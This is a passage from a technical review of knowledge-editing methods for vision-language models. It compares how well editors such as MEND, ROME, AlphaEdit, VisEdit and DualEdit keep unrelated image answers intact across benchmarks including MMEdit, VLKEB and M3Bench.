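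Papers also differ in how they describe BLIP-2. Cheng and colleagues say theirs uses the vision encoder ViT-L, while Huang and colleagues list the larger ViT-g, although both give a total size of 3.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues miscopied a score from VLKEB. They cite an image generality of 95.48 for fine-tuned LLaVA, but VLKEB reports that figure for Qwen-VL and 99.31 for LLaVA-1.5.

Results from a single group are much more consistent than results from different papers. Huang and colleagues report image locality twice for fine-tuning and SERAC, once in their main results and once as the starting point for their experiments on repeated edits. The two figures never differ by more than 1.8 points. The large differences between papers therefore seem to come from different implementations, settings and versions, and comparisons are safest between methods that one group ran under the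 same conditions.

### M3Bench: medical images and newer models

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* introduces M3Bench, a benchmark from July 2026 that changes both the questions and the scoring. M3Bench has 16,276 questions about 1,398 medical images, mostly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, from four public datasets. A language model converted the questions and answers into lists of attributes, such as the finding, the body part and the type of scan. The researchers then used these lists to find cases that differ from an edit in a chosen attribute.

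The edits correct real mistakes by the model. Four tests check whether other answers survive:

- **Same question, other image.** The model gets the question from the edit with an unrelated image. Doctors often ask one standard question about many patients, and an edit should not make the model answer from the question alone.
- **Other question.** The model gets a question about a different clinical attribute.
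- **Other type of scan.** The model gets a case with the same finding in, say, an MRI scan instead of an X-ray.
- **Other finding.** The model gets a question about a second finding in the edited image.

M3Bench calls the second test "text locality", but that test's questions come with images, so this report treats all four tests as measuring forms of image locality.

The score counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit:

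locality = 1 − (answers right before and wrong after) / (answers right before)

An unedited model scores 1, so the measure, unlike the strict formula in *DualEdit*, does not penalize existing mistakes. Changes from one wrong answer to another also do not affect the score. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before the edit and gets 45 of those 60 right afterward, its locality is 0.75, regardless of its answers to the other 40.

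The models also write their answers freely. The researchers wrote their own evaluation code because, they say, existing editing libraries use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words as it predicts each next one. Free writing is closer to ordinary use, because an early wrong word can affect the rest of the answer.

The four editors tested, MEND, LoRA, GRACE and BalancEdit, all change the language side of the model. LoRA trains small additional matrices in every feed-forward block of the language model. GRACE and BalancEdit store each edit with a gate that applies it only when the model's internal state is close enough to the stored one. The table shows the range of scores across six models for single edits, in percent. Four of the models are medical, and the other two, Qwen3.5-2B and Janus-Pro-7B, are general models newer than those in the earlier benchmarks.

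| Method | Reliability | Same question, other image | Other question | Other type of scan | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18–56 | 38–62 | 52–77 | 69–93 | 4–26 |
| GRACE | 57–77 | 46–79 | 47–78 | 78–96 | 4–27 |
| BalancEdit | 96–100 | 48–66 | 76–96 | 72–98 | 18–58 |
| LoRA | 95–100 | 17–65 | 57–90 | 58–95 | 18–50 |

GRACE on Qwen3.5-2B preserved the most correct answers when the same question came with another image, at 79%, and had a reliability of 77%. On the same model, BalancEdit installed 99% of the edits but preserved only 58% of the answers, and LoRA preserved 25%. Poor image locality therefore persists in models newer than those of 2023, although those tested here are also small.

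These percentages are not directly comparable with VLKEB's, partly because many of the questions have few possible answers. In the test with other images, the most common answers are "No" (1,285 cases) and "Yes" (1,247), and half of the questions have at most two different answers across their images. A model that ignored the image and always gave the answer it was edited to give would still be right about some of the patients, whereas a model that called every city "Fort Smith" on VLKEB would get almost no credit.

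MEND does much worse here than on VLKEB. It installs at most 56% of the edits and preserves at most 62% of the answers when the question stays the same. Free generation and the repeated question both make the test harder, but MEND was also set up differently. Huang and colleagues trained it for up to 45,000 steps and let it change three layers. The M3Bench researchers trained it in one pass over their training edits, with a far higher learning rate, and edited only the final layer. The lower scores show that MEND's good locality does not automatically carry over to a new setting, but not which of these changes was responsible.

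Scores are highest for other types of scan, perhaps because these cases share the edited finding. If the edit teaches the model to recognize pneumonia, the new answer may also be correct for another scan that shows pneumonia, so an edit that spreads too far does little harm. Scores are lowest for other findings in the edited image, where the model has to change one answer about an image and keep another.

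That last result is hard to reconcile with the scores for other questions. The paper defines both tests as asking another question about the edited image, yet on BioMed-Qwen, one of the medical models, MEND preserved 69% of the answers in the first test and 4% in the second. According to the appendix, the first test uses questions about cases that share the edit's disease label, drawn from across images. If many of those questions use a different image, the test is easier than its definition implies, which may explain the gap.

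The researchers conclude that editors which change weights directly, such as LoRA, have very poor locality, while editors with a gate preserve more. After single edits, the results on other images are mixed. LoRA and BalancEdit, which has a gate, score within two points of each other on three of the four medical models. The gate made a clear difference on the fourth, LLaVA-Med, where BalancEdit preserved 59% and LoRA 40%, and on the two general models, where BalancEdit led by more than 30 points. LoRA's lowest scores in the paper are on other questions after 200 successive edits.

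To explain the failures, the researchers studied how the models represent medical images and questions internally. They scaled the representation vectors of 4,000 image-text pairs to length 1 and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction:

R = ‖(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N‖

R is close to 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions. For the medical models it was about 0.9, and the average cosine similarity between pairs was about 0.8. The second figure adds little to the first, because R² is the average cosine over all pairs and 0.9² is 0.81. Medical training made the crowding worse. On one dataset, R was 0.825 for LLaVA and 0.888 for LLaVA-Med.

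The researchers argue that, in such a narrow space, an edit aimed at one disease will easily disturb its neighbors. This is plausible but not certain, because a high R can result from one large component that all the vectors share. An editor that responded only to the remaining differences could still tell the diseases apart.

They also edited Huatuo-7B, another medical model, on brain and lung questions and checked its representations of the abdomen and heart. LoRA shifted the average representation of all four topics, while BalancEdit shifted almost only the two edited ones. The researchers link this to the methods' difference in locality. The pattern matches the scores for other questions but not those for other images. After 200 edits to this model, LoRA preserved 59% of the correct answers when the same question came with another image, and BalancEdit preserved 34%.

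## How a change to language weights reaches answers about images

Apart from MEND's, most edits to the language weights in MMEdit and VLKEB also changed many answers about unrelated images. A short argument predicts this damage:

1. The language model applies the same weights to image vectors and text vectors.
2. An edit fits those weights to a single case.
3. Editing methods that come from text-only models protect only text inputs.
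4. Nothing therefore holds the answers about images in place.

Each premise is true of some models and methods, but the conclusion follows only where all three hold. MEND is a counterexample. The argument also does not explain the poor image locality of visual-side fine-tuning or SERAC, which do not change the original language weights.

### Where the image enters the answer

Image and text vectors pass through the same layers. In slightly simplified notation from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, layer l updates the vector h at position n as follows:

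h(n, l) = h(n, l−1) + a(n, l) + m(n, l)

The attention output a brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward output m transforms the vector at that one position.

This formula applies to BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. Models that use cross-attention do not send image vectors through these layers. However, their text vectors take in information from the image and then pass through the language weights, so an edit to those weights could also affect their answers about images.

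VLKEB's scores confirm that an edit made with one kind of input can change answers to the other. After their language weights were fine-tuned on a question about a picture, the models changed roughly 10% to 29% of their answers to unrelated questions without a picture.

Chen and colleagues studied which layers use the image, mainly in LLaVA-1.5 with questions from MMEdit. They first measured how much each layer contributes to an important answer word, such as "bear". The final vector at the last position is the sum of its starting value and all the attention and feed-forward outputs added to it. Multiplying each output by the matrix that converts vectors into word scores shows how much that output adds to the score for "bear". Chen and colleagues combined this score with the probability that the output alone would give to "bear", because a high probability can come from a very small score.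 Deep layers contributed much more than shallow ones.

Next, Chen and colleagues added random noise to one image vector at a time and measured how much the attention output at the last position changed direction. In the layers with high contributions, the output was most sensitive to the parts of the image that showed the objects in the question. They hypothesize that early layers gather the meaning of the question at the last position, and that later layers use it to extract information from the relevant image regions.

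The evidence for the later stage is better than for the earlier one. The contribution measure counts only what an output adds directly to the final score, so an early layer can score low even if later layers depend on its output. We would expect low scores if early layers gathered information from the question, but the scores don't show that they do. A more direct test would stop the last position from attending to the image, first in the early layers and then in the late ones, and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Basu and colleagues, which found that the last few image vectors already influence how the model handles the prompt's visual constraints in its first layer, so some image information seems to move early.

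If the hypothesis is right, common language-side edits act where the model has already combined question and image, because they change only the last few layers. A change to the last layer's feed-forward weights affects the vectors at the image positions, but no later layer uses those vectors, so the change can reach the answer only at the positions where the model predicts the next token. Han and colleagues found that current editing methods alter text representations far more than visual ones. Such edits can still change answers about images, because the vector at a text position can already contain information from the image.

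### How much of an edit reaches another input

Suppose a user asks the same question used in the edit, but about a photograph of another city. The vector at the last position will partly resemble the one for Wichita Falls because the wording is the same. For a single linear layer, we can calculate how much of the edit applies to this second input.

The calculation uses ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for text-only models that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To decide where to edit, they ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL. They disturbed the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The effect of restoring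 feed-forward outputs at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, so ROME edits a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer.

ROME treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns the output Wk for an input vector k. Meng and colleagues compute the input for the edited fact, k*, by averaging over several contexts. They then search for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the subject otherwise keeps its identity.

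The edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* = v*. Many matrices would do this. ROME chooses the one that causes the smallest total squared change in the layer's outputs for a sample of other inputs, which are its protected inputs. If these are the columns of a matrix K, then C = KKᵀ summarizes how strongly they use each direction, and the solution is:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*·C⁻¹k*), where r = v* − Wk*

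The vector r is the change that the edit case needs. Multiplying Δ by any other input k gives r times a single number:

s(k) = (k·C⁻¹k*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*)

The update moves the output for every input along the same line, and s(k) is the fraction of the edit that input k receives. This fraction is 1 for the edit case, 0 for an input the edit doesn't affect, and negative for an input whose output moves in the opposite direction.

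The factor C⁻¹ reduces the update in directions that are common in the protected inputs and enlarges it in directions that are rare in them, where a change has little effect on the outputs for those inputs. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text, and *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) gives the sample size as 100,000. If image inputs lie along directions that are rare in Wikipedia text, ROME does not limit the update in those directions.

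A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Each input has three features: the wording of the question, general image content, and details specific to the edited case. The edited case has all three, so k* = (1, 1, 1). If the protected inputs are text only, let C = diag(1, 0.01, 0.01), so they use the wording feature heavily and the other two hardly at all. If they include images, let C = diag(1, 1, 0.01).

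When only text inputs are protected, an unrelated image input (0, 1, 0) receives 100/201 (0.498) of the edit, while an unrelated text input (1, 0, 0) receives 1/201 (0.005). When the protected inputs also include images, each of these two inputs receives 1/102 (0.0098). The table adds other inputs and a column for an update with no protected inputs, where C is the identity matrix.

| Input | Features | No protection | Text protected | Text and images protected |
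|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit case | (1, 1, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Edited photograph, new wording | (0, 1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Unrelated text question | (1, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Unrelated image question | (0, 1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.498 | 0.010 |
| Same question, very different city | (1, 1, 0) | 0.667 | 0.502 | 0.020 |
| Same question, similar-looking city | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.510 |

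Protecting only text raises the share of the edit that reaches the unrelated image question from 0.333 to 0.498, because the penalty shifts the edit from the wording feature to the other two. The share for the same question about a very different city falls slightly, because part of its overlap with the edit was in the wording. Adding images to the protected inputs reduces both shares to 2% or less. The edited photograph with a new wording still receives 99% of the edit, so protecting image answers barely reduces generality in this example.

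The column without protection describes the update that changes the weights least overall. A single step of plain gradient descent has the same form, because the gradient for one input vector is the product of that vector and an error signal. Limiting the size of the weight change does not specifically protect image answers, because it restricts changes in every direction equally, whether or not other inputs use that direction. Fine-tuning in practice is more complicated. It takes many steps over several tokens, and optimizers such as AdamW, which Huang and colleagues used, rescale each weight's change separately.

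If all input vectors have the same length, the fraction of an unprotected edit that reaches another input equals the cosine similarity between that input and the edit case. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* found crowding in medical models, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. If the inputs to the edited layer were equally similar, a plain update would pass about 80% of the edit to a typical other case. The crowding is therefore more worrying for plain fine-tuning than for ROME, because an update that used such cases as protected inputs would largely avoid the component they share.

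The example assumes a single linear layer, one input vector per question and features that vary independently. In a real model, the change also passes through later layers, which may amplify or cancel it. The fraction measures a shift in the layer's output, not the share of answers that change. A model that was confident in its answer may keep it for an input that receives half the edit, while a small shift can change the answer if two candidates were nearly tied.

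The most important assumption is that text inputs hardly use the image feature. Training the connector makes image vectors usable by the language model, so real image and text inputs probably share many directions. The more directions they share, the better a text sample protects image answers. Comparing the layer's inputs for Wikipedia passages with those for image questions would show how serious the problem is in a given model.

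ROME takes k* from the last token of the subject's name, but the question "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" never names Wichita Falls. Applying ROME to the running example would also require choosing a position that the original method does not specify. An editor could use the last image position or the end of the question, and the overlap with other inputs would depend on that choice.

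### Null-space editing has the same blind spot

*AlphaEdit* (2024) appears to offer a stronger guarantee. ROME penalizes edits that affect protected inputs, whereas AlphaEdit rules them out. It collects the protected inputs in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions they do not use (the null space). A projection matrix P then removes every other direction from the update. The edit therefore has no effect on an input that lies entirely within the protected directions. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the method's central theoretical claim is that editing provably leaves the model's behavior on preserved knowledge unaffected.

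Real data use almost every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit needs a threshold. As *FisherEdit* (2026) explains, directions with eigenvalues above the threshold count as occupied, and the edit can use the rest. In the constructed example, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of C. With text-only protection and a threshold of 0.1, only the wording feature is occupied. For a single edit without further penalties, the fraction becomes:

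s(k) = (k·Pk*) / (k*·Pk*)

The unrelated text question now receives exactly 0, and the unrelated image question receives 0.5, almost the same as with ROME. If the protected inputs include images, they occupy the image feature too, and both questions receive 0. The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the protected sample.

The projection does not depend on the edit, so it can be calculated once and reused for any later editing task, which *AlphaEdit* presents as an advantage. Reuse is risky for a vision-language model because a projection calculated from a text corpus does not protect answers about images. Nothing in the procedure would reveal the problem, and text locality would look excellent.

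Adding images to the sample can weaken the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that projection weakens an edit whose input lies largely in the occupied directions. In the example, protecting images leaves only one of the edit's three features available. If nothing distinguished the photograph of Wichita Falls from other photographs, no direction would remain for the edit. A threshold that is too low also makes the edit impossible. At 0.005, all three features would count as occupied.

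AlphaEdit also penalizes large updates. For a single edit, the penalty reduces every fraction by the same factor, including the edit's own, so it can improve locality by making the edit weaker. *FisherEdit* raises the possibility that most of the preservation comes from this penalty or the threshold rather than the projection.

### Locality losses

MEND and Knowledge Editor learn how to protect other inputs instead of calculating it from a matrix. Mitchell and colleagues train MEND's editor networks to minimize this loss:

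L = c · [−log p_edited(y′ | x′)] + KL( p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc) )

Here x′ is an input equivalent to the edit case, y′ is its new answer, and x_loc is a protected input. The constant c sets how much a successful edit counts relative to an unchanged output. The second term is the locality loss.

MEND makes each edit from a single case, but its editor networks were already trained on thousands of others. From that training they can learn which parts of a gradient tend to do damage, so they don't need the protected inputs at the time of the edit.

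For one token, MEND changes a weight matrix by the product of an altered error signal and an altered input vector ũ, so the layer's output for another input k changes in proportion to ũ·k. Training MEND's networks can reduce this leak by removing from ũ the directions that protected inputs commonly use, much as ROME does by replacing k* with C⁻¹k*. But MEND's loss is computed from the model's final probabilities, so a large change inside the layer can go unpenalized if those probabilities stay the same, whereas ROME penalizes every change in the layer's output equally.

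In Mitchell and colleagues' original work, the protected inputs (x_loc) are text, such as a question about which team Messi plays for. If every x_loc is text, the training loss cannot detect a change in the answer about a photograph, however large. Including image questions among the protected inputs allows the loss to detect such changes, and the method does not require MEND to edit the visual side.

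For MMEdit, Cheng and colleagues describe a divergence constraint on text questions from Natural Questions and another on image questions from OK-VQA. At least some of the borrowed methods, as adapted, therefore protect answers about images as well as text, so MEND's high image locality on MMEdit is to be expected. The test is favorable to MEND, however, because it also uses OK-VQA questions.

MEND also did well on VLKEB's harder image questions. Huang and colleagues credit this partly to MEND's locality constraint and partly to the detailed information it receives about each token. Training MEND once with only text among the protected inputs and once with images added would separate these explanations. If the protected inputs explain MEND's image locality, that locality should fall sharply in the text-only version, while text locality stays about the same.

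### Does Knowledge Editor protect image answers?

Huang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues disagree about this, and Cheng and colleagues use the protection to explain why Knowledge Editor's edits carry over less well to new pictures. The original paper settles part of the disagreement. De Cao and colleagues limit how far the outputs on protected inputs may move, and during training they tighten the limit by multiplying it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of the edits.

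Knowledge Editor as published therefore has a locality constraint, so Huang and colleagues' statement that it lacks one can be true only of their own version. They describe that version's inputs, edited layers and learning rates, but not its training loss. Its protection seems to have been weaker, since Knowledge Editor's text locality was much lower on VLKEB than on MMEdit. Both benchmarks take their text-only questions from Natural Questions, so VLKEB's harder image questions cannot explain the drop. It may instead be due to a missing constraint or to the different edits and training settings.

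De Cao and colleagues edited text-only models, so the original constraint does not cover images. Any protection for image answers has to come from the adaptation, as it does in Cheng and colleagues' account of MMEdit.

### Why random images are not enough

A locality loss that includes images can still fail to protect near neighbors. These are inputs that share the edit case's picture or wording but should keep their own answers. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, MEND's training loss gave the penalty for changes on unrelated inputs the same weight as the edit itself. Those inputs presumably came with images, since all the benchmark's questions do. But after editing with MEND, the model lost many correct answers when the edit's question was paired with another image.

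The training settings may be partly responsible, and so may the choice of protected inputs. Mitchell and colleagues sample the protected input x_loc independently of the edit so that the two are very likely to be unrelated. An editor trained this way seldom has to distinguish between images of two patients paired with the same question, or between two cities with similar buildings. In the constructed example, the similar-looking city still receives 0.510 of the edit after images are added to the protected inputs, because those images hardly use the feature that the city shares with Wichita Falls.

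Directly protecting that city creates another problem. Its features are (1, 1, 0.5), so it differs from the edit case only by 0.5 in the last feature. To give the edit case a fraction of 1 and this city a fraction of 0, the update must give the last feature a weight of 2, and the other two weights must add up to −1. If they are split evenly, the unrelated text question and the unrelated image question each receive −0.5, a shift half as large as the edit in the opposite direction. A real layer has thousands of features, so it has more ways to avoid this conflict. But the smaller the difference between two inputs, the larger the weights a linear update needs to separate them, and the more the update can disturb other inputs that use the same features.

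## Editing the language side, the visual side or both

In fine-tuning experiments on VLKEB, visual-side edits mostly damaged image answers more than language-side edits did. These results do not suggest that shared language weights are the main cause of poor image locality, because if they were, moving the edit to the visual side should fix it. But plain fine-tuning does nothing to protect other inputs, so a fairer test would use editors that do and change only which module is edited. No study does exactly this, but several come close enough to separate the effect of the module from the effects of training and gates.

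### MMEdit's component comparison

Cheng and colleagues applied MEND, Knowledge Editor and fine-tuning to different parts of two models. In BLIP-2, they edited either the Q-Former or the language model. In MiniGPT-4, they edited either the projection that follows the Q-Former or the last few language layers. On BLIP-2, MEND had a reliability of 99.4% when it edited the language model and 65.2% when it edited the vision module.

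They attribute the gap to where each edit acts. Changing the last language layer alters the output directly, while changing the vision module alters only the language model's input, which they argue has less impact. They also suggest that the model may store factual knowledge about different modalities in separate parameters, and the language model has most of the parameters.

This comparison provides little evidence about image locality, because it measures how many edits succeed and not what happens to other answers. The explanation also conflicts with the fine-tuning results in the same paper. On BLIP-2, fine-tuning the Q-Former succeeded on about three percentage points more of the question edits than fine-tuning the last language layer did. On MiniGPT-4, the success rates were 36.3% for the visual side and 0.1% for the language side. Fine-tuning the Q-Former also changed more than 90%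 of BLIP-2's answers to unrelated image questions, so its impact was not small. The 34-point gap may therefore have more to do with MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues designed for language models, than with visual modules in general.

### The connector against the last language layer

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, repeats the fine-tuning comparison on newer models. For each edit, the researchers fine-tuned either the connector or one matrix in the last language layer, with up to 30 updates. They stopped early to limit overfitting and chose the learning rate on separate development data. Both kinds of edit succeeded at least 98.5% of the time, so differences in reliability explain little of the gap in locality.

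| Model | Module | Weights changed | Image generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Connector | 27 million | 25.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Last language layer | 25 million | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Connector | 40 million | 22.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Last language layer | 50 million | 70.3 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Connector | 4.4 million | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Last language layer | 59 million | 62.4 | 82.7 |

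On all three models, the connector edit preserved fewer unrelated image answers and carried the new answer over to fewer new pictures. The researchers conclude that changing the connector directly disrupts the alignment between images and text. The number of weights changed does not explain the result, because the two edits changed almost the same number on the smaller Qwen model, and on Gemma the connector edit changed less than a tenth as many and still did more damage.

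The choice of module made a difference of 6 to 10 points here. Other choices mattered more. Changing the examples used to train a gate, while keeping the edited layer fixed, moved image locality by as much as 34.5 points. The scores for the last language layer are also far above the 20 to 37 obtained on VLKEB by fine-tuning the same part of the model. The models, questions and scoring all differ, but early stopping and a tuned learning rate probably explain some of the improvement.

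### VisEdit: an adapter on the image positions

Chen and colleagues designed VisEdit, an editor for the visual side, around their finding that deep language layers draw on the image regions relevant to the question. VisEdit freezes the whole model and inserts a trainable adapter at a single layer: layer 19 in BLIP-2, 18 in LLaVA-1.5 and 17 in MiniGPT-4. The adapter sits inside the language model, but it changes only the vectors at image positions, which makes this a visual-side edit. For the running example, it would work like this:

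1. VisEdit runs the photograph of Wichita Falls, the question and the answer "Fort Smith" through the model and stores the vectors from the adapter's layer.
2. When a new picture arrives, each of its image vectors takes in a mixture of the stored vectors through cross-attention. Call this mixture cₙ for image position n.
3. A component called the influence mapper gives each image position a strength sₙ between 0 and 1.
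4. The adapter adds the mixture to the image vector in proportion to that strength, and the remaining layers process the result as usual.

In symbols, with hₙ for the original image vector:

sₙ = σ( f₁(hₙ) · f₂(e) )

new hₙ = hₙ + sₙcₙ

The vector e is the stored vector at the last token of the edit's question. The functions f₁ and f₂ are small two-layer networks, and σ converts their product into a strength between 0 and 1. A strength near 0 leaves an image region as it was, so the mapper acts as a soft gate on each region.

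In these models the image comes before the question and attention only reaches backward, so neither the image vectors nor the strengths depend on the question. VisEdit would therefore change the vectors for the Wichita Falls photograph in the same way whether the user asked "Which city is this?" or "Is it raining?", and only the later layers could keep the two answers apart. MMEdit does not test this consequence of the design.

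Chen and colleagues edited LLaVA-1.5 to describe a skateboarder as playing football. After the edit, the model still relied on the image region around the skateboard, and they infer that the adapter had turned the vectors there into a representation of football. A question about what is under the man's feet would draw on the same altered vectors, so the edit could also change the answer to that question.

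### How VisEdit learns to leave other answers alone

Chen and colleagues train the adapter on thousands of sample edits, much as Mitchell and colleagues train MEND. Let i be the edited picture, x the question and y′ the new answer. With i′ as another picture of the same thing and x′ as a rephrased question, the editing loss is:

L = −log p(y′ | i, x) − log p(y′ | i′, x) − log p(y′ | i, x′) + KL(image) + KL(text)

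All the probabilities come from the edited model. The first term rewards reliability and the next two reward generality. The last two are locality losses, one for an unrelated image question and one for an unrelated text question.

Three more terms train the influence mapper. One raises the strengths for the edit case and its equivalents, and another lowers them for unrelated pictures. The third makes the strengths follow the image regions that the model relies on to answer the edit's question. Chen and colleagues find these regions by adding noise to image vectors. Training took about two days on two A800 processors.

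VisEdit had a reliability of 98.83 and an image locality of 92.30 for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions. Chen and colleagues also tested VisEdit on LLaVA-1.5 with parts of the method removed one at a time. The table compares those results with results for two language-side editors from the same paper, MEND and LTE ("Learning to Edit"). LTE fine-tunes the language model to follow editing instructions placed before the question.

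| Editor | Reliability | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
| VisEdit | 95.99 | 94.12 |
| VisEdit without the loss that lowers strengths on unrelated pictures | 95.50 | 86.72 |
| VisEdit without the influence mapper | 93.13 | 83.84 |
| LTE | 94.16 | 81.65 |
| MEND | 92.30 | 81.13 |

The full VisEdit method leads LTE and MEND by more than 12 points on image locality. Without the mapper, the adapter applies the edit at full strength to every region of every image, and the lead shrinks to 2 to 3 points. Most of VisEdit's advantage therefore seems to come from controlling where the edit applies rather than from editing the visual side.

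Image locality also depended on the adapter's depth. On BLIP-2, it was 84.51 with the adapter at the first layer, 92.30 at layer 19 and 85.98 at layer 30. At layer 30 reliability also fell, to 86.22, probably because too few layers remained to carry the change from the image positions to the answer.

### Why text locality is 100

VisEdit scores exactly 100 on text locality in every test that Chen and colleagues report. The score follows from the design, as it does for edits to the encoder or the connector. VisEdit's adapter changes only image positions, and a question without a picture has none.

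Text locality scores can hide the fact that an edit left text-only answers unchanged. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, connector edits to the smaller Qwen model score 93.0 on text locality, although the paper notes that text-only inputs bypass the connector. GRACE, whose gate rarely opens, also scores 93.0, and the two methods match on the other text-only test. The same pattern appears on the other two models. Most likely, 93.0 is the score that the paper's evaluation gives to unchanged answers.

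### DualEdit's attention and noise experiments

Shi and colleagues object that VisEdit ignores the text side. Before designing DualEdit, which edits both the text and visual sides, they ran two experiments on LLaVA-1.5 with 1,000 random samples.

Shi and colleagues first measured how much attention the text vectors and image vectors receive at each layer. The average text vector received much more than the average image vector, and only a few image vectors in each layer scored high. Both averages peaked in shallow layers, though not in the same ones. They conclude that the two modalities differ in importance within a layer and from layer to layer.

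However, average attention per vector is a poor measure of a modality's importance, because LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image vectors. If a prompt had 30 text vectors, the image as a whole would receive about as much attention as the text even if the average image vector received only a nineteenth as much as the average text vector. Many image vectors also show background that is irrelevant to the question.

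In the second experiment, Shi and colleagues added random noise to the image vectors, the text vectors or both at one layer, and measured the divergence between the original and disturbed outputs. The sensitive layers differed between images and text. When both received noise, the resulting pattern was not simply the sum of the separate effects, which is a reason to test joint edits directly rather than predict them from single-side results.

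Neither experiment shows where an edit would be most selective. Adding noise shows which layers can change the output, but a good edit has to change it for some inputs and not for others. Shi and colleagues chose the adapter positions by trying different layers, not from these experiments. They kept the positions with the best reliability, layer 16 for text and layer 19 for images, which are both deeper than the attention peaks.

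### How DualEdit works

DualEdit has two adapters that use cross-attention in the same way as VisEdit's. The first, at layer 16, combines the text vectors of the current input with stored vectors from the edit case. The second, at layer 19, does the same for the image vectors. Each adapter has its own trained matrices, and the model's original weights stay fixed.

There is no influence mapper. A single gate switches both adapters on or off, using the vector at the last position of the input. If h_e is that vector for the edit case and h_i is the one for the current input, the gate computes their cosine similarity:

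sim = (h_e · h_i) / (‖h_e‖ ‖h_i‖)

The adapters run if the similarity reaches a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set at 0.8 for BLIP-2 and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5. Otherwise the original model answers by itself.

The last position is a sensible choice because its vector can contain information from both the picture and the question. Shi and colleagues compared gates based on the last-position vectors, the ordinary image vectors and the ordinary text vectors. Only the last-position vectors separated the benchmark's rephrased edit cases from its unrelated questions, and they separated them well.

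DualEdit trains its adapters with the same kinds of loss terms as VisEdit: reliability, generality for new pictures and new wordings, and locality for unrelated questions with and without a picture. The adapters therefore learn to preserve answers to unrelated image questions even before the gate is added. Training ran for up to 50,000 steps and took about a day on two H100 processors.

With the gate, DualEdit's image locality on MMEdit's questions was 99.89 for BLIP-2 and 99.61 for LLaVA-1.5. The BLIP-2 score is 15 points higher than the 84.90 that Shi and colleagues report for VisEdit, but less than 8 points higher than the 92.30 that Chen and colleagues measured for it.

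### The gate produced the image locality

Shi and colleagues also tested each adapter alone and both together, with and without the gate. The table shows the results for BLIP-2 on MMEdit's questions.

| Edited positions | Gate | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, layer 16 | No | 97.79 | 85.28 | 71.28 |
| Image, layer 19 | No | 95.89 | 100.00 | 77.96 |
| Both | No | 98.29 | 90.53 | 72.02 |
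| Text, layer 16 | Yes | 97.79 | 100.00 | 99.88 |
| Image, layer 19 | Yes | 95.89 | 100.00 | 99.90 |
| Both | Yes | 98.29 | 100.00 | 99.89 |

Without the gate, editing both sides preserved fewer image answers than editing the image positions alone. The visual side had no consistent advantage over the language side. Across layers 16 to 19, image locality ranged from 71 to 80 for text adapters and from 76 to 78 for image adapters, and the highest score, 80.05, came from a text adapter at layer 19.

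Adding the gate raised image locality by 22 to 29 points and removed almost all difference between the modules. The three gated scores lie within 0.02 points of each other, which is less than the value of a single answer (about 0.05 points with 2,093 test edits). DualEdit's near-perfect image locality therefore came from the gate rather than from joint editing, and a gated editor that changed only text positions would have done equally well on this measure.

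Reliability and both generality scores are the same to two decimal places with and without the gate. The gate must therefore have opened for practically every edit case, rephrased question and new picture in the test, while staying closed for almost every unrelated question.

Training included a locality loss that penalized changes to unrelated image answers, but more than a quarter of them still changed when both adapters were active without a gate. Image locality also depended on the layer, and was between 26 and 32 when both ungated adapters were in the first five layers.

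### The same gate on different modules

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* includes an experiment that varies which parts of the model are edited while keeping the type of gate fixed. The researchers combined BalancEdit's gate with LoRA's small trainable matrices and applied them to Huatuo-7B. They edited the late language layers, the late and middle layers, or all of them, and then added the connector and the vision encoder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct when the edit's question was paired with an unrelated image.

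| Edited modules | Late layers | Late and middle layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 37 | 57 | 61 |
| Language model and connector | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| Language model, connector and vision encoder | 41 | 58 | 62 |

Editing all the language layers instead of only the late ones raised these scores by 18 to 24 points, while adding visual modules changed them by at most 6. Reliability also rose, from 68% to 93% when only the language model was edited, so weaker editing does not explain the higher locality.

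One result does favor adding the connector. On questions about a different clinical attribute, editing the connector along with the late language layers preserved 83% of correct answers, compared with 60% for those layers alone. The advantage disappeared when all the language layers were edited, with scores of 78% and 80%. The researchers recommend editing the late layers and the connector as the best overall balance, and found no consistent gain from adding the vision encoder. Because every version edited the language model, the experiment doesn't show how a purely visual edit would perform behind the same gate.

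### What editing both sides added

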